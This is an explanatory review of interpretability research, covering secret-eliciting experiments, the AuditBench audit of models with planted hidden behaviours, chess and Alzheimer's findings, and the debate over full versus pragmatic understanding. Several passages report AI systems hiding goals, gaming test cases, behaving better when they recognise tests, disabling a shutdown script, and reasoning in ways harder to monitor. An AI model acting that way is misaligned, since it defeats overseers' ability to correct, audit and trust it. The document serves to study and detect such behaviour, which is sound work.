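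In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to keep three kinds of secret: a word they gave hints about, an instruction written in code, and the user's gender. A smaller language model then tried to guess the secret. Its guesses generally improved when it was shown words from the logit lens or features from a sparse autoencoder. The same methods mostly didn't help when applied to the original model, which had no secret, so the trained models' activations did reveal information about the secrets.

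Black-box methods still worked better. The most effective ones began a sentence such as "My secret is:", either in the model's own answer or in a reply from the user, and let the model finish it. They worked more than 90% of the time for the coded instruction and the user's gender. When the model was asked directly about the secret word, no method revealed much. A model can refuse to answer without using its secret, so its activations may not represent the secret at that moment.

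An earlier version of the experiment made the internal methods look much better. The researchers trained the models on a small set of examples about the secret, which left traces of it throughout their activations. When they mixed ordinary conversations into the training data, the internal methods lost most of their advantage in finding the secret word. A planted secret can be much easier to find inside a model than one it has picked up naturally.

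*AuditBench* contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B altered to have hidden behaviours, 14 in all, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests. Sheshadri and colleagues let an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 have an ordinary chat with each model and usually use one extra tool. The agent ended each run with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

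| Extra tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Another AI writes varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Another AI sets up conversations in which the model writes the user's part | 53.2% |
| Another AI writes varied openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Internal tools averaged 46.9% on the easiest group of models, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models trained more strongly not to confess, they did slightly worse than chat alone. Steering towards honesty often misled the agent by making models admit to faults they didn't have.

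The agents also failed to use good evidence. When a model secretly wrote programs that only passed particular test cases, the sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agents asked general questions about coding and did not discover the behavior. In another case, features about government and regulation helped them discover a bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 without those features. They found the same bias in 15 of 16 runs when another AI wrote openings for the model's answers.

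These results also make the black-box methods look somewhat better than they are. Letting the model continue a text worked best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, perhaps because they could reproduce what they had read. A model that develops a fault by accident is unlikely to have been trained on documents describing that fault. On the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and been strongly trained not to confess, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

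How well autoencoders compare on other tasks depends heavily on the alternative researchers choose. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) found that simple methods using language models were competitive with autoencoders at finding differences between models. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that autoencoders produced valid hypotheses more often than language models when comparing several models at once, but about equally often in simpler comparisons. A survey, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), notes that autoencoders looked good for classifying text when the competing classifier read only the last token's activation. In other work, their apparent advantage shrank when the competing classifier combined information from all the tokens.

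Internal methods can still outperform prompting. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and others in which an agent compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. The agent identified the subject of the fine-tuning significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model.

It makes sense to question the model and search its data first, at least when the aim is to find out what it does. Questioning is less reliable for finding out why, because a model may conceal its reasons or have no access to them, as when Claude gave a false account of how it had added 36 and 59.

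### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero outputs only moves and evaluations of positions, so it can't answer questions. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut and others looked for new chess ideas in its activations. For each idea, they searched for a direction that distinguished positions along AlphaZero's preferred line of play from positions along worse lines. They chose the direction whose entries had the smallest total absolute value, so that it depended on as few activations as possible.

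The researchers then discarded directions that patterns in human games could explain, and kept only ideas that another AI system could learn from examples. Four grandmasters, three of them rated between 2700 and 2800, tried to solve puzzles that illustrated the remaining ideas. The grandmasters then studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for those puzzles before trying new puzzles based on the same ideas.

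| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

The first three players each had 12 puzzles per stage and the fourth had 16. Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. The fourth player solved only one more puzzle than before.

In one position, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first placed it two squares further along the same diagonal, to provoke a pawn move that weakened the area around Black's king, and then retreated it. Players know this trick, but here it also prepared a queen sacrifice several moves later. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this idea before studying AlphaZero's play and two of four afterwards. Another player, given puzzles on a different idea, found AlphaZero's move at first but missed it in a later puzzle.

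The players improved on new puzzles, so they did more than memorise solutions. But no comparison group studied ordinary AlphaZero games, so practice or easier puzzles could account for some of the improvement. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the players learned to predict AlphaZero better. The study didn't test whether they won more games.

### From DNA models to a blood test

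In biology, researchers can check a feature against databases or new experiments. In 2024, Elana Simon and James Zou found features in a protein model that matched known binding sites and structural patterns. They also used features to find labels missing from protein databases. In Evo 2, a genome model released in 2025, researchers found features for the boundaries between coding and non-coding parts of genes. Most of these matches confirm that the methods can find real biology, but don't add to what biologists already know.

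Goodfire's *Life Sciences* reports record accuracy, measured against the public database ClinVar, in predicting which of 839,000 genetic variants cause disease. Accurate predictions are useful to doctors, but they don't by themselves explain how a variant causes disease.

The best candidate for a new finding is about Alzheimer's disease. Dying cells release short fragments of DNA into the blood. The company Prima Mente trained Pleiades, a model with 7 billion weights, on DNA sequences and the chemical marks on them (methylation). The trade publication GEN reports that Pleiades can identify what type of cell a fragment came from. A classifier built on Pleiades could also detect Alzheimer's from blood samples, but nobody knew what it relied on.

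In Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, researchers expected the classifier to rely on methylation, which earlier studies had linked to the disease. Probes could recover both methylation and DNA fragment length from the activations. The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder and used gradients to find which features affected the classifier's output. Nine features accounted for most of its performance, and all nine were closely related to fragment length.

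To test this, Goodfire built a much simpler model that used only fragment lengths and did not need Pleiades at all. From 2,478 measurements, such as the share of short fragments in a particular region of the genome, they kept the 11 that were most consistently useful in data from 81 people. They then tested the model on 25 people from a separate study, using AUROC, on which guessing scores 0.5:

| Information used | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
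|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Estimated cell types | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

The combined model scored 0.51 on patients with Parkinson's disease, which suggests that it doesn't simply detect any disease of the brain.

This result comes closer than the chess study to meeting the strict test, because the simple model's accuracy doesn't depend on whether the autoencoder described Pleiades correctly. Goodfire calls it the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a model of this kind. But with only 25 people, the confidence intervals for fragment length and methylation overlap, so the data don't establish that length is the better signal. Cancer researchers were already using fragment lengths to detect tumours, so someone could have tried the same measurements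 on Alzheimer's without studying a network, though the network gave Goodfire a reason to try them first.

The result also doesn't show that Alzheimer's changes the fragments. Their lengths might instead reflect how clinics collected the samples, much as the COVID-19 classifiers had learned features specific to particular hospitals. The separate group of patients reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. Goodfire is now testing the signal in larger groups, and laboratory experiments are still needed to show what connects it to the disease.

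## Why do these methods work on networks nobody designed to be readable?

The loss depends only on a network's outputs, so nothing in training required the Alzheimer's classifier to rely on something as simple as the length of DNA fragments. A trained network could have resembled a cryptographic hash function, a program that scrambles its input so thoroughly that even people who know every step can only find the result by running it. Yet parts of real networks are much more orderly. Researchers have several explanations, which lead to different expectations about larger networks.

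### Solutions that generalise follow the task

A network can't answer new questions from memory alone. If a task has a simple structure, a solution that uses that structure works on every input, and may need smaller weights than memorising the answers would.

The best evidence comes from a network that adds numbers modulo 113, where counting returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 50 = 37. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out almost the whole algorithm it had learned. The network has one layer, four attention heads, 512 neurons and about 230,000 weights, some 500 times fewer than the smallest GPT-2. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums.

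The network turns each number a into an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. It stores the cosine and sine of this angle. The attention heads and neurons then combine the two numbers using the identities

cos w(a+b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin w(a+b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

Adding 113 to a number turns its angle through k full circles, so the network needs no extra step to wrap around to 0. The logit for each possible answer c is a sum of terms of the form cos w(a + b − c), which all equal 1 when c is correct.

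One frequency would barely separate the correct answer from some wrong ones. With k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 still scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is almost a full circle. The network therefore uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and the answer that is wrong by 8 would score only 1.4.

Sums of these terms account for 95% of the variation in the logits. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits greatly increased the loss, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. Removing the ten directions in the neurons' activations that carry the cosines and sines of these frequencies raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that random guessing would give.

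The network memorised the training sums within about 1,400 passes through the data, but didn't get the other sums right until after about 10,000, a delay called grokking. The trigonometric algorithm had been forming for thousands of passes before this seemingly sudden improvement. Nanda and colleagues detected it by removing the five frequencies and measuring the loss on the training sums, which rose steadily as the network came to depend on them. From about pass 9,400, the network dropped its memorised answers. The researchers attribute this to weight decay, a penalty on large weights, because the trigonometric solution needs smaller weights. Without this penalty or something similar, their networks never generalised. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) likewise divides such a network into a circuit that generalises and one that memorises.

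*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same identities in a very different kind of network, an image generator that had learned the task from pictures. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that changing the training settings can produce different circuits for the same task, and proposes a more abstract algorithm that these circuits share.

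People can also miss structure that is there. Networks that learned to multiply modulo a prime number seemed to use a messy mixture of all frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that they looked messy because researchers had analysed them with mathematics suited to addition. Multiplication can be turned into addition by writing each number as a power. Modulo 7, for example, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Since 2 is the second power and 6 is the third, their product is the fifth power, which is 5. Described as adding exponents, the networks' algorithm is about as tidy as the one for addition.

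A large model may also solve a specific task with a more general method. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When the researchers patched activations from such questions into ordinary addition prompts, the model output the predicted sum, or the sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases. The same 28 neurons in one layer handle months, weekdays, hours and plain sums.

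These neurons also use circles, but with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 instead of 12. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) explains that the model needs several because 4, 9, 14 and 19 all fall at the same point on a circle with period 5. Llama's method is readable, but it isn't the one the tiny network suggests, which is counting around a circle of 12 months.

### Layers read one another through matrices

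A neuron starts by computing a weighted sum of the residual stream, so it can read a feature that lies along a direction in one step, as a linear probe does. A feature stored in a more complicated way would usually take more layers to recover. Elhage and colleagues give this as one argument for the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent features as directions. They point out that the vast majority of a network's computation is linear.

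In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every feature is a direction, from a weak one, in which some are. The classic example comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "queen" is roughly "man" minus "woman". Even there, the pattern depends on the test, as one well-known set of vectors solved 75% of such analogies on one benchmark and fewer than 30% on a larger one.

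Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, explain why predicting the next token favours this pattern. Let f be the vector for the text so far and g(y) the vector for a possible next token y. The logit of y is f·g(y), so the log odds of "king" against "queen" are

f·[g(king) − g(queen)].

Suppose the text doesn't reveal the person's sex, and the odds of male against female are the same for monarchs as for other people. Then this expression must equal f·[g(man) − g(woman)] for every such text, so the two difference vectors can differ only in directions perpendicular to f for all of these texts.

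The odds are rarely so uniform in real text. The researchers therefore also proved that, for a simplified loss in which the vectors f stay fixed, gradient descent (the usual training procedure) eventually makes all the differences for one concept parallel even without equal odds. Simulations and tests on LLaMA-2 supported the theory. But Lee and colleagues point out that both results apply only to the last layer, whereas researchers often use probes and steering in the middle layers.

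Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, studied what happens inside the network. They take the difference between the average activations for squares and circles, once for red shapes and once for blue ones, and compute the cosine between the two differences. A cosine of 1 means that shape has the same direction in both colours. In a simple network without nonlinearities, training ends with a cosine of

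(1 − r)/(1 + r), where r = √(ν_x ν_y).

The numbers ν_x and ν_y measure how strongly shape and colour interact in the inputs and in the desired outputs, relative to the effect of shape alone. If ν_x is 1 and ν_y is ¼, then r is ½ and the cosine is ⅓. If shape and colour don't interact in the desired outputs, ν_y is 0 and the cosine is 1, however strongly they interact in the inputs. Adding layers brings the directions closer together, while nonlinearities push them apart. The second effect also appeared in Gemma 4, and in an image network trained for the same study, the cosine levelled off well below 1.

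Some features don't fit the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis. Lee and colleagues list a recurrent network that stores positions in a text as concentric shells, and language models that arrange numbers in a spiral. They also cite Merullo and others, who found linear representations of relations that are common in the training text, such as countries and their capitals, but not of rarer ones, such as companies and their chief executives. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) suggests that directions can also be unstable.

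The weak version of the linear representation hypothesis is almost impossible to refute, because finding one feature that isn't a direction doesn't show whether the others are. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is several related hypotheses.

### Why the days of the week form a circle

The best-known exception is mild. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, and the months in another. No single direction puts the days in order, but two directions are enough to describe the circle, and linear probes can recover both.

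Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive such circles from how often words occur near each other. They found that for two months this depends mainly on how far apart they are in the calendar. The four seasons make a simpler example. Suppose that a season's score is p with itself, q with each neighbouring season and r with the opposite one. In the order spring, summer, autumn, winter, the table of scores is

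p q r q
q p q r
r q p q
q r q p

Word-vector models learn the strongest patterns in such a table, its leading eigenvectors. Multiplying the table by either (1, 0, −1, 0) or (0, 1, 0, −1) gives the same list multiplied by p − r. If neighbouring seasons occur together more often than opposite ones, these two lists are the strongest patterns once the average is removed. With the two lists as coordinates, spring is at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1), so the seasons lie in order around a circle.

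The months still formed a circle after the researchers deleted every sentence that mentioned two months. The use of many other words also varies with the time of year, and those words carry the same information. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other symmetries, including those of musical chords.

This explains where the shape comes from, but not whether the model calculates with it. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* reported that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use their circles to answer questions about days and months. Feucht and colleagues found the circle in Llama-3.1-8B at the word for the month, and again in later layers near the answer, but not where the model does the addition. Both findings could be right if the model reads the month from one circle, adds in some other way, and writes the answer to another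 circle. Claude 3.5 Haiku does seem to calculate with the curve it uses to count the characters in a line.

### Design choices made for performance

Some choices that engineers made to improve performance also make networks easier to analyze. Because every layer adds to the same residual stream, researchers can divide a logit into contributions from each layer. Attention weights show where each head takes information from. Nonlinearities that act on one neuron at a time make neurons a natural unit of study. Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares a network's weights to a compiled program and its architecture to the machine that runs it. Knowing the machine makes the program much easier to reverse engineer.

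Cammarata attributes the readable last layer of his retrained InceptionV1 to this kind of accident. The network that adds modulo 113 partly supports this explanation. Of its 512 neurons, 433 work mainly with one frequency, as expected if the nonlinearity ties the computation to individual neurons. But setting the additive path around the neurons to zero did not change the network's accuracy, so that part of the residual stream did not make the network readable.

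Other common design choices make networks harder to read. Layer normalisation rescales the whole vector, so the contributions to it no longer simply add up, and Nanda and colleagues left it out of their network. Nonlinearities give individual neurons a distinct role, but they also weaken the linear directions that probes rely on. As long as engineers choose designs for performance, a future architecture could be easier or harder to read than the transformer.

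### Few concepts matter at once

If only a few of a model's features matter for any one token, people can explain an answer while ignoring almost all the others. A cake recipe, for example, rarely involves chess or DNA sequences, so an explanation of it can usually leave out the features for those topics. Elhage and colleagues suggest that a real network may noisily approximate a much larger one in which every feature has its own neuron and most neurons are inactive at any given time.

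Anthropic's largest sparse autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet used no more than about 0.0025% of its working features on a typical token. This is weak evidence that the model uses few features at a time, because the autoencoder's training penalises active features. Goodfire's test on Qwen is less circular. Researchers ablated all but the strongest neuron activations in the chosen experts, and the loss rose only slightly. Palit and colleagues found that toxicity was easiest to read at layers where a few strong features dominated the probe's score. The pattern was weaker for truth, which seems to depend on more features at once.

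A network can be readable without this kind of sparsity. The network that adds modulo 113 uses all five of its frequencies for every sum. People can understand it because it has few parts in total.

### Different networks, human text

If networks with different designs learn the same features, those features probably reflect the data, and methods that work on one network should work on others. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that vision and language models increasingly represent the same inputs as similar, and that they are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

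Part of their evidence comes from 1,024 captioned Wikipedia pictures. For each picture, researchers use a vision model's activations to find the 10 most similar pictures, and a language model's activations to find the 10 captions most similar to that picture's caption. The score is the share of the 10 pictures whose captions are also among the 10 captions.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) measured an agreement score of 0.135 between a vision model and a language model (chance would give about 0.01). The score fell to 0.008 with 15 million items to match against. In a small collection, both models may match one car with another because nothing closer is available. In a large one, the vision model can match it with a car in the same pose, while the language model matches it with a caption about the same make. Pairs of models of the same kind still agreed. The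 researchers also found that recent, stronger language models no longer agree more closely with vision models.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some similarity measures give larger networks higher scores even when their activations are unrelated. One reason is that researchers often report the best match among all pairs of layers. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so the deeper networks are more likely to get a high score by chance. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled which items belonged together and measured how high the scores still were. After the correction, most of the convergence in overall structure disappeared, but the networks still agreed on which items were nearest neighbours.

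*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replies that the earlier tests had changed two things at once. The researchers connected all the items in each network by the set of links with the smallest total length. With the same correction, more capable models shared more of these links, so the agreement extends beyond nearest neighbours. The lengths of the links matched much less across models, so models seem to converge on which things are related rather than on exactly how similar they are.

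Agreement of this kind is weak evidence that networks compute in the same way. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) measured a similarity between models of 0.875 before they reached a decision and 0.274 afterwards. It also found that untrained networks were more alike than trained ones, which suggests that much of the similarity comes from the architecture. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the philosophical objection that networks might agree because of spurious correlations rather than because they represent the same reality. A theorem described in *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) gives firmer but narrower support for convergence. It shows that, under specific conditions, certain linear properties hold either in all models that give the same probabilities or in none of them.

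These features must also resemble human concepts for people to read them. Training on human text makes this more likely, because predicting the text well requires tracking many of the distinctions its writers made. But the structure of a task can be enough, since AlphaZero's activations contained readable chess concepts even though it never saw a human game. Claude's way of adding 36 and 59 differs from the method taught in schools, even though its training text contains many explanations of that method. Training on human text may therefore make a model's concepts more familiar to people than its procedures.

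### Researchers can inspect and repeat everything

Unlike neuroscientists, researchers who have a network's weights can return it to exactly the same state as often as they like and change one number each time. For example, Nanda and colleagues could remove each of 56 frequencies in turn and measure the loss.

Complete access to a network's intermediate results makes it much easier to reject a wrong explanation, but it doesn't make the right one simple. This access helps only if the network has some structure to find. Anyone can inspect every intermediate result of a cryptographic hash function too, but that doesn't reveal a simple explanation of its output.

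### Did researchers choose the easy cases?

Perhaps the methods don't work as well as they seem to. Researchers may have published the simple cases and read too much into the rest. Modular addition, Othello and completing a sentence with a name all have short solutions that people can write down, which is part of why researchers chose them. Lindsey and colleagues were satisfied with their attribution graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Cammarata writes that he never saw another circuit like the one that introduced superposition to the field, yet that circuit influenced research for years.

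People can easily read too much into a pattern such as the circle of weekdays. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) found evidence in Llama-3.1-8B against an earlier suggestion that positions between two days represent times in between, such as late on Monday. When they moved an early activation around the circle at a constant speed, the output changed in seven steps rather than smoothly. Adding a clock time to a sentence moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Unrelated phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far as clock times did. Moving the activation halfway to the next day had almost no effect on the model's prediction of the hour a train would leave.

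The activations also cluster around the seven days in ordinary text, with none in between. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie on a circle, and that researchers drew the curve connecting them. Language models also write convincing descriptions of features in untrained networks, which is further evidence that both they and people can find meaning that training did not put there.

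If changing a structure inside a network alters the output as predicted, researchers didn't just imagine that structure. Replacing Claude's internal representation of Texas with that of California made it answer "Sacramento", and editing Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board changed its moves, even for boards that can't occur in a game. These results show that some networks contain structure that people can find and use.

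Selection bias is a more serious objection to claims about networks in general. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract. A list of successes supports this only for the behaviours listed. To find out how often it is true, researchers would have to draw behaviours at random, decide in advance what counts as an explanation, and report every failure. The one-quarter figure is a rough substitute for such a study, because the researchers who reported it chose the prompts and judged whether the graphs were satisfying.

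### What changes as networks grow?

If readability comes from solutions that generalise, more training data should make networks easier to read. Given enough data, the networks that Nanda and colleagues trained learned the general solution without a long delay. But a larger model also learns many more tasks, and they warn that its circuits are larger and more numerous. The argument from matrices applies to networks of any size, and the theory of Yang and colleagues predicts more consistent directions in deeper networks. A wider network has more room for its features, which should reduce superposition unless the number of features grows as fast. Under the Platonic hypothesis, larger models should become more alike. If researchers have mostly chosen easy cases, their success rate should fall as they study more complicated behaviour.

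Some measurements suggest that these methods work better on larger models. Swapping an unstated intermediate concept, such as "spider", changed the answer as expected more often in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 than in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Cammarata's image networks were readable at every size he tried. The evidence on convergence is mixed. You and colleagues found that shared relations increase with capability, but Koepke and colleagues found that agreement between language and vision models has levelled off.

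There is also more to explain in larger models. In Gemma 3, inneratom-ai found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but many more neurons in total. Individual parts may therefore stay readable, or become more so, while whole answers get harder to explain. None of these studies measured both the readability of parts and the difficulty of explaining whole answers across a range of language models.

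## How much has been explained, and would a network built for transparency do better?

Measurements of how much of a network has been explained range from less than 1% to about 90%, mainly because researchers have counted different things.

| What researchers count | A reported result | What the number leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in activations that an autoencoder reproduces | At least 65% at one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet | Whether the missing part affects the output |
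| Prediction loss when reconstructions replace activations | GPT-4 did as well as a model trained with 10% of its computation | Which abilities got worse |
| Prompts with a satisfying attribution graph | About a quarter for Claude 3.5 Haiku | How typical the chosen prompts were |
| Neurons with a readable meaning | 1.7% in GPT-2, about 90% of poles in Qwen3-32B | How neurons work together |
| Weights with a readable condition for when they matter | 0.4% to 15% in four small models | What the weight does in those cases |

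An explanation can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 10 or −10 depending on a sentence's topic, and the second is 1 or −1 depending on whether the sentence is negated. A copy that keeps the first number and replaces the second with 0 reproduces 100/101, or 99%, of the variation, but loses the information the model needs to distinguish "is" from "is not". Conversely, the part of Claude's activations that the Jacobian lens can read held only 6% to 7% of the variation in a concept's vector, but had most of the effect on which concept Claude named.

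Prediction loss avoids this problem because it depends on the output, but it is an average over many tokens. If one token in 1,000 requires a chess calculation, and a reconstruction lowers the probability of the right move from 0.9 to 0.1, the average loss rises by only 0.0022.

Labelling most neurons doesn't mean we can explain most answers. If an answer depends on 50 neurons and each independently has a 90% chance of having a clear label, the chance that all 50 have one is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

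The strictness of the test matters as well. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed single weights from four small language models and recorded which predictions changed most. For each weight, a language model then proposed up to 100 conditions under which the weight might matter, such as the current token being 200, 201 or a similar number. The researchers scored each condition by switching the weight on only where the condition held:

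recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight on only there − normal loss) / (loss without the weight − normal loss)

They also calculated the recovery with the weight on only where the condition did not hold, which should be low. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.010. If the loss rises by only 0.002 with the weight on where the condition holds, the recovery is 0.8. If it rises by 0.009 with the weight on everywhere else, the recovery is 0.1. This condition would pass, because the first recovery must be at least 0.75 and the second at most 0.25. To rule out conditions that are almost always true, the researchers accepted only conditions that held for at most half of all tokens.

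About 99% of the weights in a sparse model from OpenAI are set to zero. Of the rest, 37% passed on the text used to write the conditions, compared with 12% of the weights in Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model. When weights had to pass reliably on ten new pieces of text, the shares fell to 15% and 0.4%, so the sparse model's advantage grew from a factor of three to almost 40. Some of the difference could be due to training data, since OpenAI's model was trained on Python code and Pythia on general text. In a fairer comparison, between a sparse and a dense model trained on the same collection of short stories, the shares were 9.6% and 1.5%.

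### Is complete understanding a realistic aim?

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, explains why Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. The team had spent much of 2024 trying to reduce the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders, without knowing how small the error had to be for an autoencoder to be useful. Larger autoencoders kept finding concepts that smaller ones had left in the error, and the team saw no sign that the error would disappear. Many important behaviours also now involve long written reasoning and tool use, which most existing methods handle badly.

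Google DeepMind's team now judges its work by whether it helps with a concrete task, such as finding a hidden goal, and tries the simplest methods first. Its main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved in 0% of the company's existing alignment tests but had also become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for test awareness from the model's activations, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. They made this direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and autoencoder features worked no better. The DeepMind team admits that the direction could also have contained something related to misbehaviour, but doubts that it did.

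Researchers investigated another case without needing the model's activations. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Its written reasoning suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When the researchers told it that shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied.

In a companion post, Google DeepMind's researchers call interpretability "weak at being complete or precise". They prefer to collect evidence about why a model did a specific harmful thing, a more limited task than proving that a model is safe.

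A reader of the first post objected that such planning discourages important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted what their theories would be good for. The team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do.

A few days later, Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the aim of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compares partial methods to finding a bug in a program by printing a few values at a time, which can mislead, whereas a debugger shows the program's whole state and quickly exposes wrong assumptions. Gao also expects future AI systems to be very different from current ones, so a safety method will be more reliable if people know why it works.

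Gao concedes that the strictest existing measures score every current technique at exactly zero. He thinks this leaves plenty of room for measurable progress if researchers reward rigour as well as impressive examples. A commenter on the post replies that full understanding is probably unattainable because AI systems contain much of the detail of the world they learned about. Even answering one question completely would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the network invalidates the answer. Backup heads like those in GPT-2 make that difficult in practice.

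The disagreement is partly about which questions people need to answer. A few features may be enough to explain one bad action. But to show that a model has no hidden goal, researchers would have to account for the parts they have not explained, and a method that leaves out a third of the variation can't do that.

Anthropic's team has since moved in the same direction as Google DeepMind's. Its main long-term aim had been to understand networks fully by splitting them into readable parts. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) writes that the team now focuses more on work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on new ways to describe a model's thinking at different levels of detail. One reason is the need to investigate real incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems on people and computers.

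Another reason is that written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This weakens one part of Google DeepMind's case. Reading Gemini's reasoning was the easiest way to explain why it resisted shutdown, but this would fail on a model that decided without writing anything relevant.

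The two teams' changes of priorities show that two of the best-equipped groups expect more from partial explanations in the near future, but they don't show that full understanding is impossible. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) argues that the pragmatic and ambitious approaches each get something important right and each miss something.

### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

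If large networks are too hard to explain after training, people could use models that are readable from the start. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). Her argument rests on three main premises:

1. A post-hoc explanation can't be completely faithful. If it were, it would equal the original model, and nobody would need the original.
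2. An explanation that is sometimes wrong is a poor basis for a high-stakes decision, such as whether to grant parole.
3. Readable models are often as accurate as black boxes, especially on data with meaningful columns, such as age and income.

The first premise is convincing for explanations of a whole model. For example, the network that adds numbers modulo 113 uses an algorithm short enough to write as a program, and anyone who has the program doesn't need the network. Goodfire's simple model for detecting Alzheimer's also came from studying a much larger network. Post-hoc study can therefore help people find the kind of readable model that Rudin recommends.

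Nobody has found a short program that does what a language model does, but an explanation of a particular answer or behaviour can be correct without reproducing the rest of the model. Most explanations of language models are of this limited kind. One example is the finding that Claude uses Texas as a step between Dallas and Austin.

The importance of the second premise depends on how people use the explanation. A loan applicant usually can't check it, but a researcher can test it on new text and discard it if it is wrong. So the premise is a good reason not to justify decisions with untested explanations, whether the model reads a table or a document, but a weaker reason not to use them in research.

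Tables and text differ most on the third premise. One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Three if-then rules based on age, sex and the number of earlier offences predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS. This shows that a complicated model can be unnecessary, but one example can't show how often that happens.

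Generalised additive models are a more flexible option for tables. They have the form

F(x) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

where each f is a curve that the model learns for one column. People can plot every curve and see exactly how age or income affects the prediction. But such a model can't represent two drugs that are harmless separately and dangerous together. Adding a term for each pair of columns solves this, although a table with 30 columns has 435 pairs to inspect.

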